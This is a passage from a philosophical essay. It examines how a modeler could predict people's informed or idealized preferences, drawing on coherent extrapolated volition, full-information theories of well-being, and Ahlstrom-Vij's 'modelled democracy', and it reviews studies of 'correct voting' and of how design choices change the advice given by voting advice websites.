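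- "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants, because Fred would be horrified by it if his hatred faded.
- "had grown up farther together". The model should include other people and their influence, because people don't develop in padded cells. It may leave out influences that people judge not worth following, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

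Under further clauses, the AI should leave options open where the extrapolation doesn't settle on one outcome. When people's wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The extrapolation should also proceed as people would want it to, which gives them a say in choosing the idealization.

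The clause about the people we wish we were contains a normative assumption. Fred wants Steve dead but also wants to be free of hatred, and the clause gives priority to the second desire because it is about his desires. Few people will object when the other desire is for murder. But suppose Ruth feels strong pity for dying patients and wishes she were less sentimental. It isn't obvious that her wish should override her pity. As Sobel notes, Michael Smith has argued that theories which base reasons on desires provide no grounds for favoring desires about desires over whichever desire is stronger.

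Yudkowsky also proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when the outcome is unpredictable, for example if Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance result once someone explained it. He would need a long education before a medium-distance result seemed obvious, and he would find a long-distance result incomprehensible.

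All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, and they count more heavily against doing something than against preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

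His rule is stricter for people who want to help others. They should not go beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A modeler would break this rule by overriding Ruth's vote with a verdict she would accept only after years of study.

### How the order of arguments can decide the verdict

Spread can be large even if Ruth hears every argument and nothing happens at random. Put her view of the drug on a scale where positive numbers mean support and negative numbers mean opposition. She starts at 0. She accepts an argument only if it lies within 2.5 points of her current view, and then she moves halfway to it. If her view is $x$ and the argument is at $a$, her new view is

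$$x'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x+a}{2} & \text{if } |a-x|\le 2.5\\[4pt] x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the argument at +2 describes what patients did with their extra weeks, and the argument at −2 describes what the same money would do for a neonatal ward.

| Order | View after first argument | Distance to second argument | Final view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2, then −2 | +1 | 3 (rejected) | +1 |
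| −2, then +2 | −1 | 3 (rejected) | −1 |

Ruth hears the same two arguments in either order, so requiring her to hear everything doesn't settle which verdict to use. Giving her more time widens the gap between the verdicts from 2 points to nearly 4. If she heard the +2 argument first and keeps hearing both, she moves to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches +2, whereas if she heard the other argument first, she approaches −2.

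The order of the arguments matters here only for people who start within half a point of the middle. Someone who starts at 0.6 is 2.6 points from the argument at −2, so never accepts it and finishes at 1.3 in either order. The modeler's choice of order therefore most affects people without a settled view, who are also the people whose reflective verdicts we most need to predict.

The choice of arguments also matters. Suppose someone inserts a mild argument at −1 between the two, so that Ruth hears +2, −1 and −2. She moves to +1, back to 0, and then to −1. The mild argument reverses her verdict by making the stronger argument at −2 acceptable to her.

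Order stops mattering if Ruth listens to every argument, however distant, and gives each one the same weight as her starting view. She then moves halfway to the first argument and a third of the way to the second, and ends at 0 in both orders. If she still listens to everything but always moves halfway, she ends at −0.5 when she hears −2 last and at +0.5 when she hears +2 last. Each of these is a recognizable way of being open-minded or stubborn, and the modeler has to decide which is good reasoning.

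Nobody changes their mind by exactly these rules. But a modeler who thinks order won't matter for Ruth is making an empirical claim about her and needs evidence for it.

### Whether one mind can hold all the experiences

Full-information theories also assume that one person could take in all the relevant experiences and compare them. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the theories unworkable, and Connie Rosati made similar criticisms in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"* that the theories require full understanding in imagination as well as intellect.

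Sobel begins from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, so an ideal adviser would have to do that. One way would be to live them one after another, but then the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. For example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what a particular first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

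Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life among thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so she might no longer be able to judge it properly. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. Even if it didn't, her outlook would change over time, and her advice in one year might contradict her advice in another.

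gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs the argument step by step and surveys the replies, finds its weak point in the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, incomplete experience and occasional contradictions are tolerable. Stephen Campbell, one of the writers gwern discusses, would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as people do with flavors of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that she has to adopt the outlook of a life in order to judge it. He thinks that knowing facts about the life could be enough, and he doubts that knowing what something is like involves evaluating it in any important sense.

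Another reply, described in crazy88's post, is a parliament of simulated versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with each other. No member has to hold all the experiences, but this also means that no member can compare their own life with all the others. Someone also has to choose the members. If most of the lives open to Ruth would drive her mad, choosing at random would give most of the seats to insane versions of her.

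Sobel's objection seems serious for a theory that defines a person's good in every possible case, but much less serious for a forecast about one drug. Ruth needs some grasp of what it is like to be a patient with ten more weeks, a patient without them, and someone whose treatment the same money would have paid for, but she doesn't need to compare all possible lives.

Rosati raised another problem, which also applies to smaller forecasts. A person's good must connect with what she cares about, and it is unclear why Ruth should care what a greatly altered Ruth would want. Rosati thought that full-information theories identify people too closely with their current motives, when people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replied, in a thesis on Rosati's objections, that the theories can count such ideals among a person's motives. The extrapolation would then start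 partly from Ruth's wish to be less sentimental. That gives the altered Ruth a better claim to speak for her, although it doesn't determine how much the wish should weigh against her pity.

### All the facts or the relevant ones

A modeler who gives Ruth all the facts is no longer predicting Ruth, because no human mind could hold them. Baker argues that a perfectly rational being who knew everything could not deliberate. Such a being would already be certain what it was going to do, on grounds other than its own deliberation (such as complete knowledge of its brain), so deliberating would be pointless. If Baker is right, "what she would conclude after deliberating with full knowledge" doesn't describe anything. Baker directs this argument at theories that try to explain all reasons for action, and takes no position on narrower theories about a person's own good. A modeler can avoid the argument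 by giving Ruth a finite briefing.

The obvious fix, giving her only the relevant facts, is circular if a fact is relevant when it bears on what she ought to choose. We would need to know what she ought to choose before we could write the briefing. Baker thinks this circularity commits Smith to an omniscient adviser.

Smith at first used a definition of relevance, taken from Bernard Williams, that avoids the circle. A fact is relevant to a person if learning it would dispose her to act differently, given her existing desires. A modeler could test this one fact at a time without a view about the right answer. But whether a fact makes a difference depends on what Ruth has already heard. The argument at −2 is relevant to her when she is at 0, but not once she has moved to +1. Baker similarly argues that knowing her own future actions can leave a person insensitive to facts that would otherwise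 have moved her.

The definition also counts too many facts as relevant. If Ruth would turn against the drug on learning that a foreign company makes it, then that fact counts as relevant. A modeler who leaves it out has judged that it should not affect her opinion.

### Why prefer the informed answer at all

In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asks what justifies using idealized desires instead of people's actual ones. He compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. We charge the battery because the time is independent of the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it displayed would be correct, and we would have no reason to charge the battery.

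Enoch is arguing against theorists who think that things are good for a person because she wants them. On that view, her desires don't track an independent fact about her good, so improving them seems pointless. These theorists could go back to actual desires, but then drinking the bleach is good for the person who thinks it is water. Enoch suspects that they idealize only to avoid such answers, which would mean they were relying on another standard of what is good.

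Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to track, namely what each option would be like. Someone who wants an option because she pictures it wrongly wants only what she imagines. Information makes her desire more truly a desire for that option. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample. They can do this without any idea which flavor should win.

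He adds that someone who wanted to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose full information, since nobody knows what a fully informed person would want. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already allowed in his original paper that people who openly aim to revise our ordinary concept of value, as many of these theorists do, are in a better position to justify idealizing.

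Sobel's reply seems right about information. If Ruth says yes to the drug because of a false belief about survival times, she hasn't agreed to the drug as it is. But the reply doesn't justify all the settings a modeler needs. It gives no reason to prefer the view Ruth would hold if she were more consistent, or the view she would reach in a group of twelve.

It also helps less with order than the ice cream test suggests. Testers vary the order because they assume the person has an underlying liking that toothpaste obscures. If Ruth follows the rule in the example, varying the order produces +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The average is 0, a view that neither informed version of Ruth holds.

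### Experiences that change what a person values

Sometimes a person can get an accurate picture of an option only through an experience that changes them. L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), which she wrote with Jeff Sebo, distinguishes two effects. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally* transformative if it changes a core belief, value or practice.

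Paul's main example is becoming a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people can't anticipate what parenthood will be like, and their central preferences and goals often reorganize around the child. Many parents come to prefer having had that very child, which they could not have preferred before. A person may want different things before and after the decision, and may also have different views about which desires to have.

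For Ruth, the comparable experience might be nursing her husband through his last months, which could turn her from a mild supporter of the drug into a fierce one. Perhaps she would have learned how much ten weeks are worth. Or perhaps grief and loyalty would have changed her, and she would have become just as fierce about any drug her husband had taken. A full-information theorist wants to include the knowledge and leave out the effects of grief and loyalty, but the same months would produce both.

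A modeler has one advantage over the people Paul writes about, because a forecast can rest on impersonal facts about how people in general respond. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul grants that people can consult science and the advice of friends, but she argues that this guidance is incomplete, so they must still weigh it in light of their own preferences. They could instead decide only from impersonal facts, but that would be a different way of deciding. If most people who nurse a dying relative become more supportive of such drugs, the modeler can predict that Ruth would too, without imagining what the experience is like. The forecast still doesn't show whether the widow's view should count for more than the view Ruth has now.

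### Whether different kinds of reflection agree

Four modelers, each with a month of Ruth's time, could have her reflect in different ways. One might have her volunteer in a hospice, and another might have her sit with the officials who divide up the health budget. A third might give her the studies and a quiet room, and the last might have her argue with twelve strangers. Nobody lies to her or pressures her. She might favor the drug after working in the hospice but oppose it after sitting with the officials. Studying alone might lead her to a rule about cost per year of life, while arguing with the group might lead her to a compromise that covers only younger patients.

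It is hard to call any of these a distortion, since each month would teach her something the others would not. Combining them doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide how many days she spends on the ward, how many in the budget office, and which come first. A longer period doesn't obviously help either. If a month is too short, a year is presumably better and ten years better still, and any stopping point needs a reason.

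The choice between ways of reflecting would matter little if most of them led to the same conclusions, and there are decent grounds for hoping that many do. A lot of disagreement is about facts, and shared facts reduce it. People also resemble each other. In a comment on gwern's post, torekp suggests that information changes people's desires for reasons we could identify, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, together with the features of human psychology that make people respond to them. If that is right, informed people should tend to want similar things, whatever order they learn in. Michael Smith goes further, claiming that fully rational people would want the same things, though Sobel disputed this in 1999.

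Learning the facts can also make people disagree. If one voter wants lower house prices and another wants higher ones, they may both favor zoning plan A until they learn how it would affect prices. Two people who differ about how much a dying person's claim should outweigh a newborn's can accept all the same facts and still disagree.

Whether people agree with each other is a separate question from whether each person would reach the same view by a different route. If a thousand people start at 0 and all hear the argument at +2 first, they all end at +1, but they would all have ended at −1 if they had heard the arguments in the other order. Someone who starts at +1 ends at +1.5 in either order, and someone who starts at −1 ends at −1.5, so these two people disagree even though neither verdict depends on the route. When a group converges after a shared briefing, this is therefore weak evidence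 that a different briefing would have led it to the same view.

When different routes of reflection lead to different conclusions, a modeler can accept that some questions have no single reflective verdict. torekp compares this to baldness, a useful concept even though some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we may have to say that neither life is better for her. The versions will still agree about a lot. Hardly any informed version of Ruth would want the health service to pay extra for a drug that shortened patients' lives and made them more miserable. But the pollster asked her about paying a high price for ten more weeks of life, and her informed versions could easily disagree about that.

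## Whether people can choose the idealization themselves

If Ruth's verdict on the cancer drug depends on how she reflects, a natural reply is to let her choose how to reflect. Yudkowsky includes this reply in coherent extrapolated volition by requiring that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

Under this clause, Yudkowsky has the AI check which of a person's desires and traits the person would want it to take into account. If Fred would rather his hatred of Steve not count, the AI leaves it out before working out what he wants. A companion clause lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. The programmers write a first version, which predicts what procedure people would prefer. The preferred procedure then takes over, and it might not extrapolate anyone's wishes at all.

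The programmers therefore need only an idealization good enough to find a better one. But Yudkowsky grants that they can't start from nothing. Someone has to decide how much Fred knows when he answers the question about his hatred, and how much agreement it takes to replace the first version. Yudkowsky first proposed rules that weigh people's wishes against each other. Later in the essay, he worried that such rules would make the programmers' version too hard to replace, and suggested that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite that version entirely.

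### The regress

Suppose the modeler asks Ruth how she would like to reflect. She has probably never thought about it, and she doesn't know that the order of arguments can change her conclusion. Her answer is another poorly informed judgment, and the modeler has less evidence about it than about her view of the drug. Ruth already had an opinion about the drug, and the modeler could compare her with better-informed people who had opinions too, but few people have any view on whether a weekend of reflection is enough.

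As with the zoning plans, her answer would mix beliefs with values. She might pick a group discussion over studying alone because she believes groups make fewer mistakes, or just because she likes company.

The modeler could idealize her views about methods as well. Let $I_0$ be the idealization for the drug question, and let $I_1$ be the conditions under which Ruth chooses $I_0$. Then something has to settle $I_1$:

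$$\cdots \rightarrow I_2 \rightarrow I_1 \rightarrow I_0 \rightarrow \text{verdict on the drug}$$

The modeler has to treat some level of Ruth's views about methods as final. If the modeler chooses her present views, they become the only views of hers that can't be mistaken. If she would choose to read a single newspaper, the modeler has to accept that choice, even if she would be appalled to learn what the newspaper left out. Choosing a higher level has a similar problem, since one more level of reflection could always have checked it.

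None of this matters for a question as easy as the one about Fred's paperclips. For harder questions, we might hope that choices matter less the further up the chain they are, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Two procedures that recommend themselves

The modeler could try to end the chain by looking for a procedure that Ruth would recommend after going through it. If $f(P)$ is the procedure she would recommend after going through procedure $P$, the requirement is $f(P)=P$.

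Suppose Ruth studies alone for a month. She works out how many hip operations the drug budget would pay for and turns against the drug. She also reads about confident speakers who swayed whole groups, and concludes that people should think about such questions alone.

Now suppose Ruth had spent the month debating with eleven other people. A widower describes what his wife did with her last ten weeks, and someone else raises a point about patients' children that Ruth would never have thought of. Ruth ends up supporting the drug, and concludes that people should think about such questions together.

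| What Ruth did | Verdict on the drug | Her trust in solitary study (0–10) | Her trust in group debate (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studied alone | No | 8 | 4 |
| Debated in a group | Yes | 4 | 8 |

Both procedures meet the requirement but give opposite verdicts. Averaging the ratings gives each procedure a 6. The modeler could break the tie by giving one of the two Ruths more weight, but would need a reason to. Asking again doesn't help, because each Ruth will go on recommending the procedure she has just done, so the verdict depends on which procedure the modeler runs first.

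Self-endorsement rules out some procedures. If Ruth has just come off a night shift, she may say that nobody should ask her anything until she has slept, so deciding while exhausted fails the test. But a month in a cult would probably pass, since people who became believers would recommend it. Possibly, no procedure passes. If studying alone made Ruth want to hear objections, and debating made her want some quiet, after each one she would recommend the other.

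Yudkowsky anticipated something like this, writing that different satisfactory starting points may lead to different self-consistent endpoints. The AI could look for one that stands out as best, but if several remain, he is content with any of them as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. This seems sensible for the far future, where many outcomes might be good and the main thing is to avoid the terrible ones. It doesn't help answer the question about the drug, because a country could live with either answer but still has to pick one.

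### Small steps

A more cautious approach is to improve Ruth a little at a time, taking each step only if Ruth, as improved so far, approves of it. The early steps are easy because she would like to be rested, know the right survival figure and have an afternoon to think. After a few steps, she should be better able than today's Ruth to choose the next one.

The risk is drift, where small changes that a person approves add up to a large one. Suppose Ruth's view is measured on a scale from +2 (strong support) to −2 (strong opposition), and she approves any step that moves it by half a point or less. Eight steps can take her from one end to the other. She approved each step when she came to it, but at the start she might have been horrified by the view she ended up with. That doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since a good education can also leave people with views they would once have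 rejected. We can't tell from her approvals alone whether she learned something or went wrong.

The modeler could also check the final result with someone who hasn't changed. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he points out that if Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to extrapolate their values, look at its plans and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in combat. They lose the benefit of the extrapolation if they overrule the AI, but they may miss a fault that destroys them if they refuse to look.

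Even with small steps, the modeler decides which steps to offer, how large they are and how to describe them. The description may matter most. Suppose nine out of ten people who take a course in health economics end up opposing the drug. If the modeler tells Ruth this, she may refuse the course because she supports the drug, but if the modeler doesn't tell her, she approves the course without knowing that it is likely to turn her against the drug.

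### Improvements that almost everyone accepts

The modeler could instead make only the improvements that hardly anyone would refuse, such as correcting plain factual errors. Even on these, agreement is incomplete. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, asked 375 Americans recruited online to rate eight statements about changing one's mind, including that some beliefs are too important to abandon however good the case against them. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most open to evidence, the average score was 69.8, but 19.2% of people scored at or below the midpoint.

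Across three studies with 1,692 participants, people who thought beliefs should follow the evidence tended to be more liberal, more skeptical of religious claims and less attached to traditional moral values. So if a modeler justifies revising everyone's beliefs to fit the evidence by saying that people want this, the justification applies better to liberals than to conservatives.

But this is weak evidence that a fifth of people would object to having the drug's survival figure corrected. The statements are about beliefs in general, and someone who disagrees with them may be thinking of belief in God. Ruth's neighbor could put loyalty to her principles above open-mindedness and still want to know how many weeks the drug adds. Correcting such errors is probably the safest place to start, though the modeler still decides which errors are plain. It also wouldn't give Ruth most of what she lacks,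 including the idea of opportunity cost and any experience of serious illness.

### Asking people which conditions they trust

In *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) asked 3,517 adults in 12 countries how they would decide what to do in up to six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has to choose between buying an orchard and a herd of animals for his family. In another, helping a neighbor prepare his field would mean a smaller harvest of one's own. Participants could choose to follow their gut feeling, their own reasoning, their friends' advice or the most common advice from strangers.

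In every sample, people mostly preferred to rely on themselves. In the first round, private reasoning was the most popular strategy everywhere, chosen by 37% to 60% of participants. Gut feeling came second, at 23% to 40%, while only 2% to 12% preferred the advice of strangers. People gave similar answers when asked which strategy was wisest.

Taken at face value, these results favor letting Ruth think alone in a quiet room over having her debate with eleven strangers. They also create a difficulty for idealization in general, because someone who trusts her gut feeling more than her reasoning has more or less asked the modeler not to change her answer.

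But the dilemmas were about private life, the samples weren't nationally representative, and participants couldn't choose a moderated discussion with balanced briefings. Answers also depended on the question. About 24% preferred advice when choosing between two attractive options, compared with 8.5% when their own interests conflicted with another person's. When Grossmann and colleagues asked what most people in the participant's culture would do, participants in the first round expected others to ask their friends about as often as to rely on gut feeling or private reasoning. Asking about normal practice would therefore give a modeler a different idealization than asking about personal preference.

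The method people prefer may also not be the best. In the University of Waterloo's *People disregard advice when making tough decisions*, Grossmann says the wisest moves may come when people share their private reflections with others.

Even with better surveys, the modeler would still have to decide which methods to list and whether to use each person's own choice or the majority's. If everyone gets their own choice, Ruth and her neighbor may disagree about the drug only because one of them studied alone and the other joined a group. If the majority decides, some people get a verdict from a method they distrust.

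### Letting the public choose

A public body, such as a citizens' assembly, could choose the idealization by deciding what people should learn, for how long and with whom, and which of their traits should stay fixed. This would restore some of the participation that prediction was meant to replace. It would still take much less time than having everyone deliberate about everything, because one decision about methods could cover hundreds of later predictions.

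Arbital argues that people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how to find it. Two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass would each object to an AI programmed with the other's number. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, especially if it hasn't produced an answer yet. This is a good reason to settle the idealization before running the model. In politics, though, people can often guess what the answer will be. The company that makes the drug would probably know whether it wants citizens to hear from patients first.

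The assembly also needs members and a voting rule. A commenter on Arbital's page lists some possible views on whom an AI should count: all living people equally, people in proportion to their current influence, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is obvious enough to end the argument. Arbital's own plan is to extrapolate everyone's wishes. The result then goes to an up-or-down vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, which gives them a veto that nobody else has.

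Voting on the voting rule would restart the regress. In practice, a country can use the rules it already has, which stops the regress but doesn't show that those rules are the right ones. The members would also know little about methods of reflection when they started. The advantage is that people could see what their choice led to and change it. The modeler would still have considerable discretion in turning a phrase like "a month of balanced study" into a working model.

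### Whether reasonable people could reject the model

Ahlstrom-Vij defends modelled democracy differently, by arguing that no one could reasonably object to it. The test comes from David Estlund, who holds that a political arrangement isn't legitimate if people can reasonably object to it. Estlund thinks John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes fails this test, because someone could reasonably suspect that educated people share the biases of the wealthy or the white. Ahlstrom-Vij believes that modelled democracy can pass because everyone still takes part and the model adjusts for characteristics such as wealth and race.

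One objection he considers is that democracy requires voting, and a model that changes people's answers abolishes it. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that voting is valuable as a means of getting government that follows people's preferences. Instead of voting, people would have long face-to-face interviews about their views, and he cites research showing that people will accept decisions that go against them if they feel heard. But Ruth may not feel heard if she explains at length why she supports the drug and the model then counts her as a probable no.

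Another objection is that the predicted preferences aren't really Ruth's. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a voter who chooses a policy that cuts immigration because he thinks it will help the economy. When he learns that it won't, he regrets his choice more than he regrets the same choice by a stranger, because he feels he let himself down. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as evidence that the informed preference was his real one. This is plausible for the voter, whose mistake was like Fred's with the boxes. It works less well for Ruth. Her regret can't show which preference was the real one, because she would regret having supported the drug if she studied alone and having opposed it if she debated in a group.

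He answers the charge of paternalism by saying that people deserve the most protection from interference in choices that mainly affect themselves, whereas votes affect everyone. That is a fair reply to the charge that the model treats Ruth like a child in her own affairs. But the drug decision affects everyone, which is also a reason to give everyone an actual say in it.

Estlund raised the worry that better-informed people may differ from others in some way that nobody has thought to control for. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that critics should either name the missing factor, so that modelers can include it, or admit that they are demanding certainty. No election could meet that demand, since low turnout or voter suppression may always distort the result. This is a good answer to someone who says only that an error is possible, but Estlund bases his worry on the history of such claims, which gives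 it some support even if he can't name the factor. Voters can also check for some election errors, for instance by recounting the ballots, but Ruth can't check what she would have thought.

The larger difficulty is that an objection only has to be reasonable to count under Estlund's test, even if it is incorrect. Ahlstrom-Vij acknowledges that his proposal relies on philosophical theories that not everyone accepts, and that identifying people's real preferences with their informed ones is not the standard view. It is hard to see why someone who holds the standard view would be unreasonable. Ahlstrom-Vij could answer that ordinary elections also rest on disputed ideas. That may be true, but it would suggest that the test is too strict for any system, not that modelled democracy passes it. He presents the paper as a case for further investigation and doesn't claim to show that anyone should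 adopt the system.

Ahlstrom-Vij also proposes averaging the results of all the reasonable models when people disagree about the model itself, such as which traits should stay fixed. In his example, Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, three versions of the model all shift opinion in the same direction, so the choice between them matters less. But someone has to decide which models are reasonable, and that person has much the same discretion as the modeler had before.

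A country could adopt modelled democracy by an ordinary vote, and that vote would give the model some of the authority that the philosophical argument fails to give it. Suppose that ten years later most people vote to abolish it, but the model predicts that they would keep it if they were better informed. If the actual vote counts, people's uninformed judgment decides the most important question. If the prediction counts, the model stays in place because its own output favors it, as was true of both of Ruth's procedures.

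## Supplying the facts and keeping people's stated values

The modeler still has to estimate the verdict, whoever chooses the idealization. The simplest way is to treat Ruth as the helper treats Fred in the example of the two boxes. The modeler asks her what she wants, replaces her beliefs about the options with expert information, and works out which option best fits what she wants. Because she states her values, the modeler doesn't have to infer them from her choices.

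Richard Lau and David Redlawsk brought this method to the study of elections. In *Voting Correctly* (1997), they observed that the average voter falls far short of the interest, knowledge and participation that classic democratic theory requires. They proposed a more realistic standard, under which citizens do their duty if they vote "correctly" most of the time, meaning the way they would vote with full information.

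### Two ways to judge a vote

In Lau and Redlawsk's laboratory mock primary, voters judged their own choices, and about two-thirds kept them. This test is easy to defend because nobody else decides what the voters should have wanted. It may slightly overstate how well they chose, since people don't like to admit that a choice they have just made was a mistake. It is also slow and expensive, and nobody can run it on a whole electorate.

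For real elections they compute the correct vote from survey answers. Lau and colleagues describe the three ingredients:

- what the voter prefers, which covers party, policies, the social groups the voter feels close to, candidates' personal qualities and the president's performance
- how important each of these considerations is to the voter
- where the candidates actually stand

Let $c_{jk}$ be how well candidate $j$ fits the voter's preferences on consideration $k$, from −1 to +1, and let $w_k$ be the importance of that consideration, from 0 to 1. The candidate's score is

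$$U_j=\sum_k w_k\,c_{jk}$$

and the correct vote is for the candidate with the highest score. By this measure, an average of 75.1% of voters chose correctly in the nine US presidential elections from 1972 to 2004. The figure was lowest in 1980, at just under 51%, and highest in 2004, at just over 85%. A coin toss between two candidates would be correct half the time.

In the laboratory, the computed measure agreed with the voters' own informed judgment in just over 74% of cases. If we take that judgment as the standard, the measure was wrong about roughly one person in four, which is about as large as the share of real voters it counts as mistaken. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the national average may still be about right. But a modeler who wants to replace Ruth's vote with her computed one needs the measure to be right about her individually.

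The computation also assumes that survey respondents who scored above the median on political knowledge know the facts. Lau and colleagues call these respondents "experts" and use their average opinion to determine where each candidate stands. This seems fine for a candidate's position on abortion, but they also use the average to rate the president's job performance, which people with different values dispute. If the better-informed half of the public leans toward one party, some of that leaning will end up in everyone's computed vote.

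A different problem is that the importance weights treat a low-information person's lack of knowledge as a lack of concern. Few of the surveys asked people directly how much each issue mattered to them, so Lau and colleagues inferred this from people's willingness to answer questions about the candidates, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. If Ruth can't say where the candidates stand on drug funding, the measure treats drug funding as unimportant to her.

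The weights made little difference to the estimated share of correct votes. Lau and colleagues also tried weighting the considerations equally, and averaging them instead of adding them up. In most years, all four versions gave estimates within two percentage points of their mean, and no estimate was ever more than five points from it, though the versions could still disagree about individual voters.

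### Voting advice websites

Voting advice websites do a similar computation. A user responds to about 30 policy statements, and the site compares the answers with the positions of parties or candidates and lists the closest matches. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues report in *Voting Advice Applications* (2026) that such sites have appeared in more than 80 countries. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times during the 2025 federal election. Designers of these sites have to make the same kinds of choices as a modeler, and researchers can rerun the same answers under different choices to see how the results change.

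Suppose Ruth responds to three statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Ruth | Party X | Party Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The health service should pay for the cancer drug | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| The government should raise the fuel tax | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The town should allow more houses | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Sum of distances from Ruth** | | **3** | **4** |
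| **Sum of squared distances from Ruth** | | **9** | **8** |

The site recommends X if it adds up the distances, but Y if it squares them first, because squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. (Many sites use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, which ranks the parties in the same order as Y's formula.) We can't choose between the formulas from Ruth's three answers, because they don't show whether she would rather have a party that agrees with her completely on two issues and opposes her on the third, or one that is moderately far from her on two.

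The winner also depends on how the site weights the issues and which ones it includes. If Ruth marks the drug as especially important and the site counts it double, Y wins under the summed distances as well, by 4 to 6. Y also wins if the site leaves out the fuel tax.

### How often the choice of formula matters

Reversals are easy to construct with three statements and two parties, but they are also common on real sites. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used people's actual answers on StemWijzer, the most popular Dutch site, to recalculate the advice under other spatial models, which place voters and parties and measure the distance between them in different ways. A majority of users would have received different advice under another model. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) found that changing the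 matching method could make the Swiss site Smartvote recommend a party up to 105% more often.

Even rounding people's answers can change the advice they get. In *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, Rosema and Louwerse (2016) used data from a site for Dutch local elections, where people answered by moving a slider that recorded a number from 0 to 100. They rounded the answers of 7,318 users and of the parties to shorter scales, then recalculated the matches.

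| Number of points on the shorter scale | Users who kept the same top party |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | 89% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 2 | 49% |

The longest scale isn't necessarily the best, because people may not mean anything by the difference between 62 and 65. StemWijzer offers only "agree", "disagree" and "neither". It explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that people vote either for or against a proposal, so slight agreement doesn't matter. That argument is reasonable, but designers of other sites also have good reasons for using five-point scales.

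The full ranking of parties was much more stable than the top match. With a 5-point scale, the distances between users and parties correlated at 0.95 with the original distances, but about a quarter of users got a new top party. Rosema and Louwerse therefore recommend that sites show users a ranked list and put less emphasis on the best match. This is good advice for a website, whose users can choose from the list themselves, but a modeler who has to return one verdict can't follow it.

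Designers also have to decide how far apart the answer options are. Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, studied a Danish site that treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from neutral to "agree". Doubling the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" changed the top candidates for 37.7% of voters and the top parties for 21.9%. Halving it changed them for 28.2% and 16.6%. A larger step favored candidates with moderate answers over those with strong answers, and a smaller step did the reverse.

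The site keeps no record of users' answers, so Knudsen and colleagues simulated voters by randomly altering some of real candidates' answers. They also counted it as a change when a tie for first place appeared or disappeared. The exact percentages therefore may not hold for real users. But Ruth's answers give only the order of "agree" and "strongly agree", so nobody knows how far apart the two are in her mind.

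These results look much worse than Lau and colleagues' comparison of weights, partly because that comparison used national totals, in which individual changes can cancel out. The number of options probably matters too, since an American usually chooses between two major candidates, while a Dane in 2026 had up to 132, many of them close together.

### Which questions to ask

A voting advice site can use only the values it asks about. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) tested how much the choice of statements affects which party a person is matched with. They studied a site for the 2007 Belgian election, whose designers, political scientists from four universities, had drawn up a balanced list of 50 statements and planned to use 36. A random sample of 1,000 Belgians responded to all 50. The researchers then picked 500,000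 random sets of 36 statements and worked out each person's best-matching party under each set.

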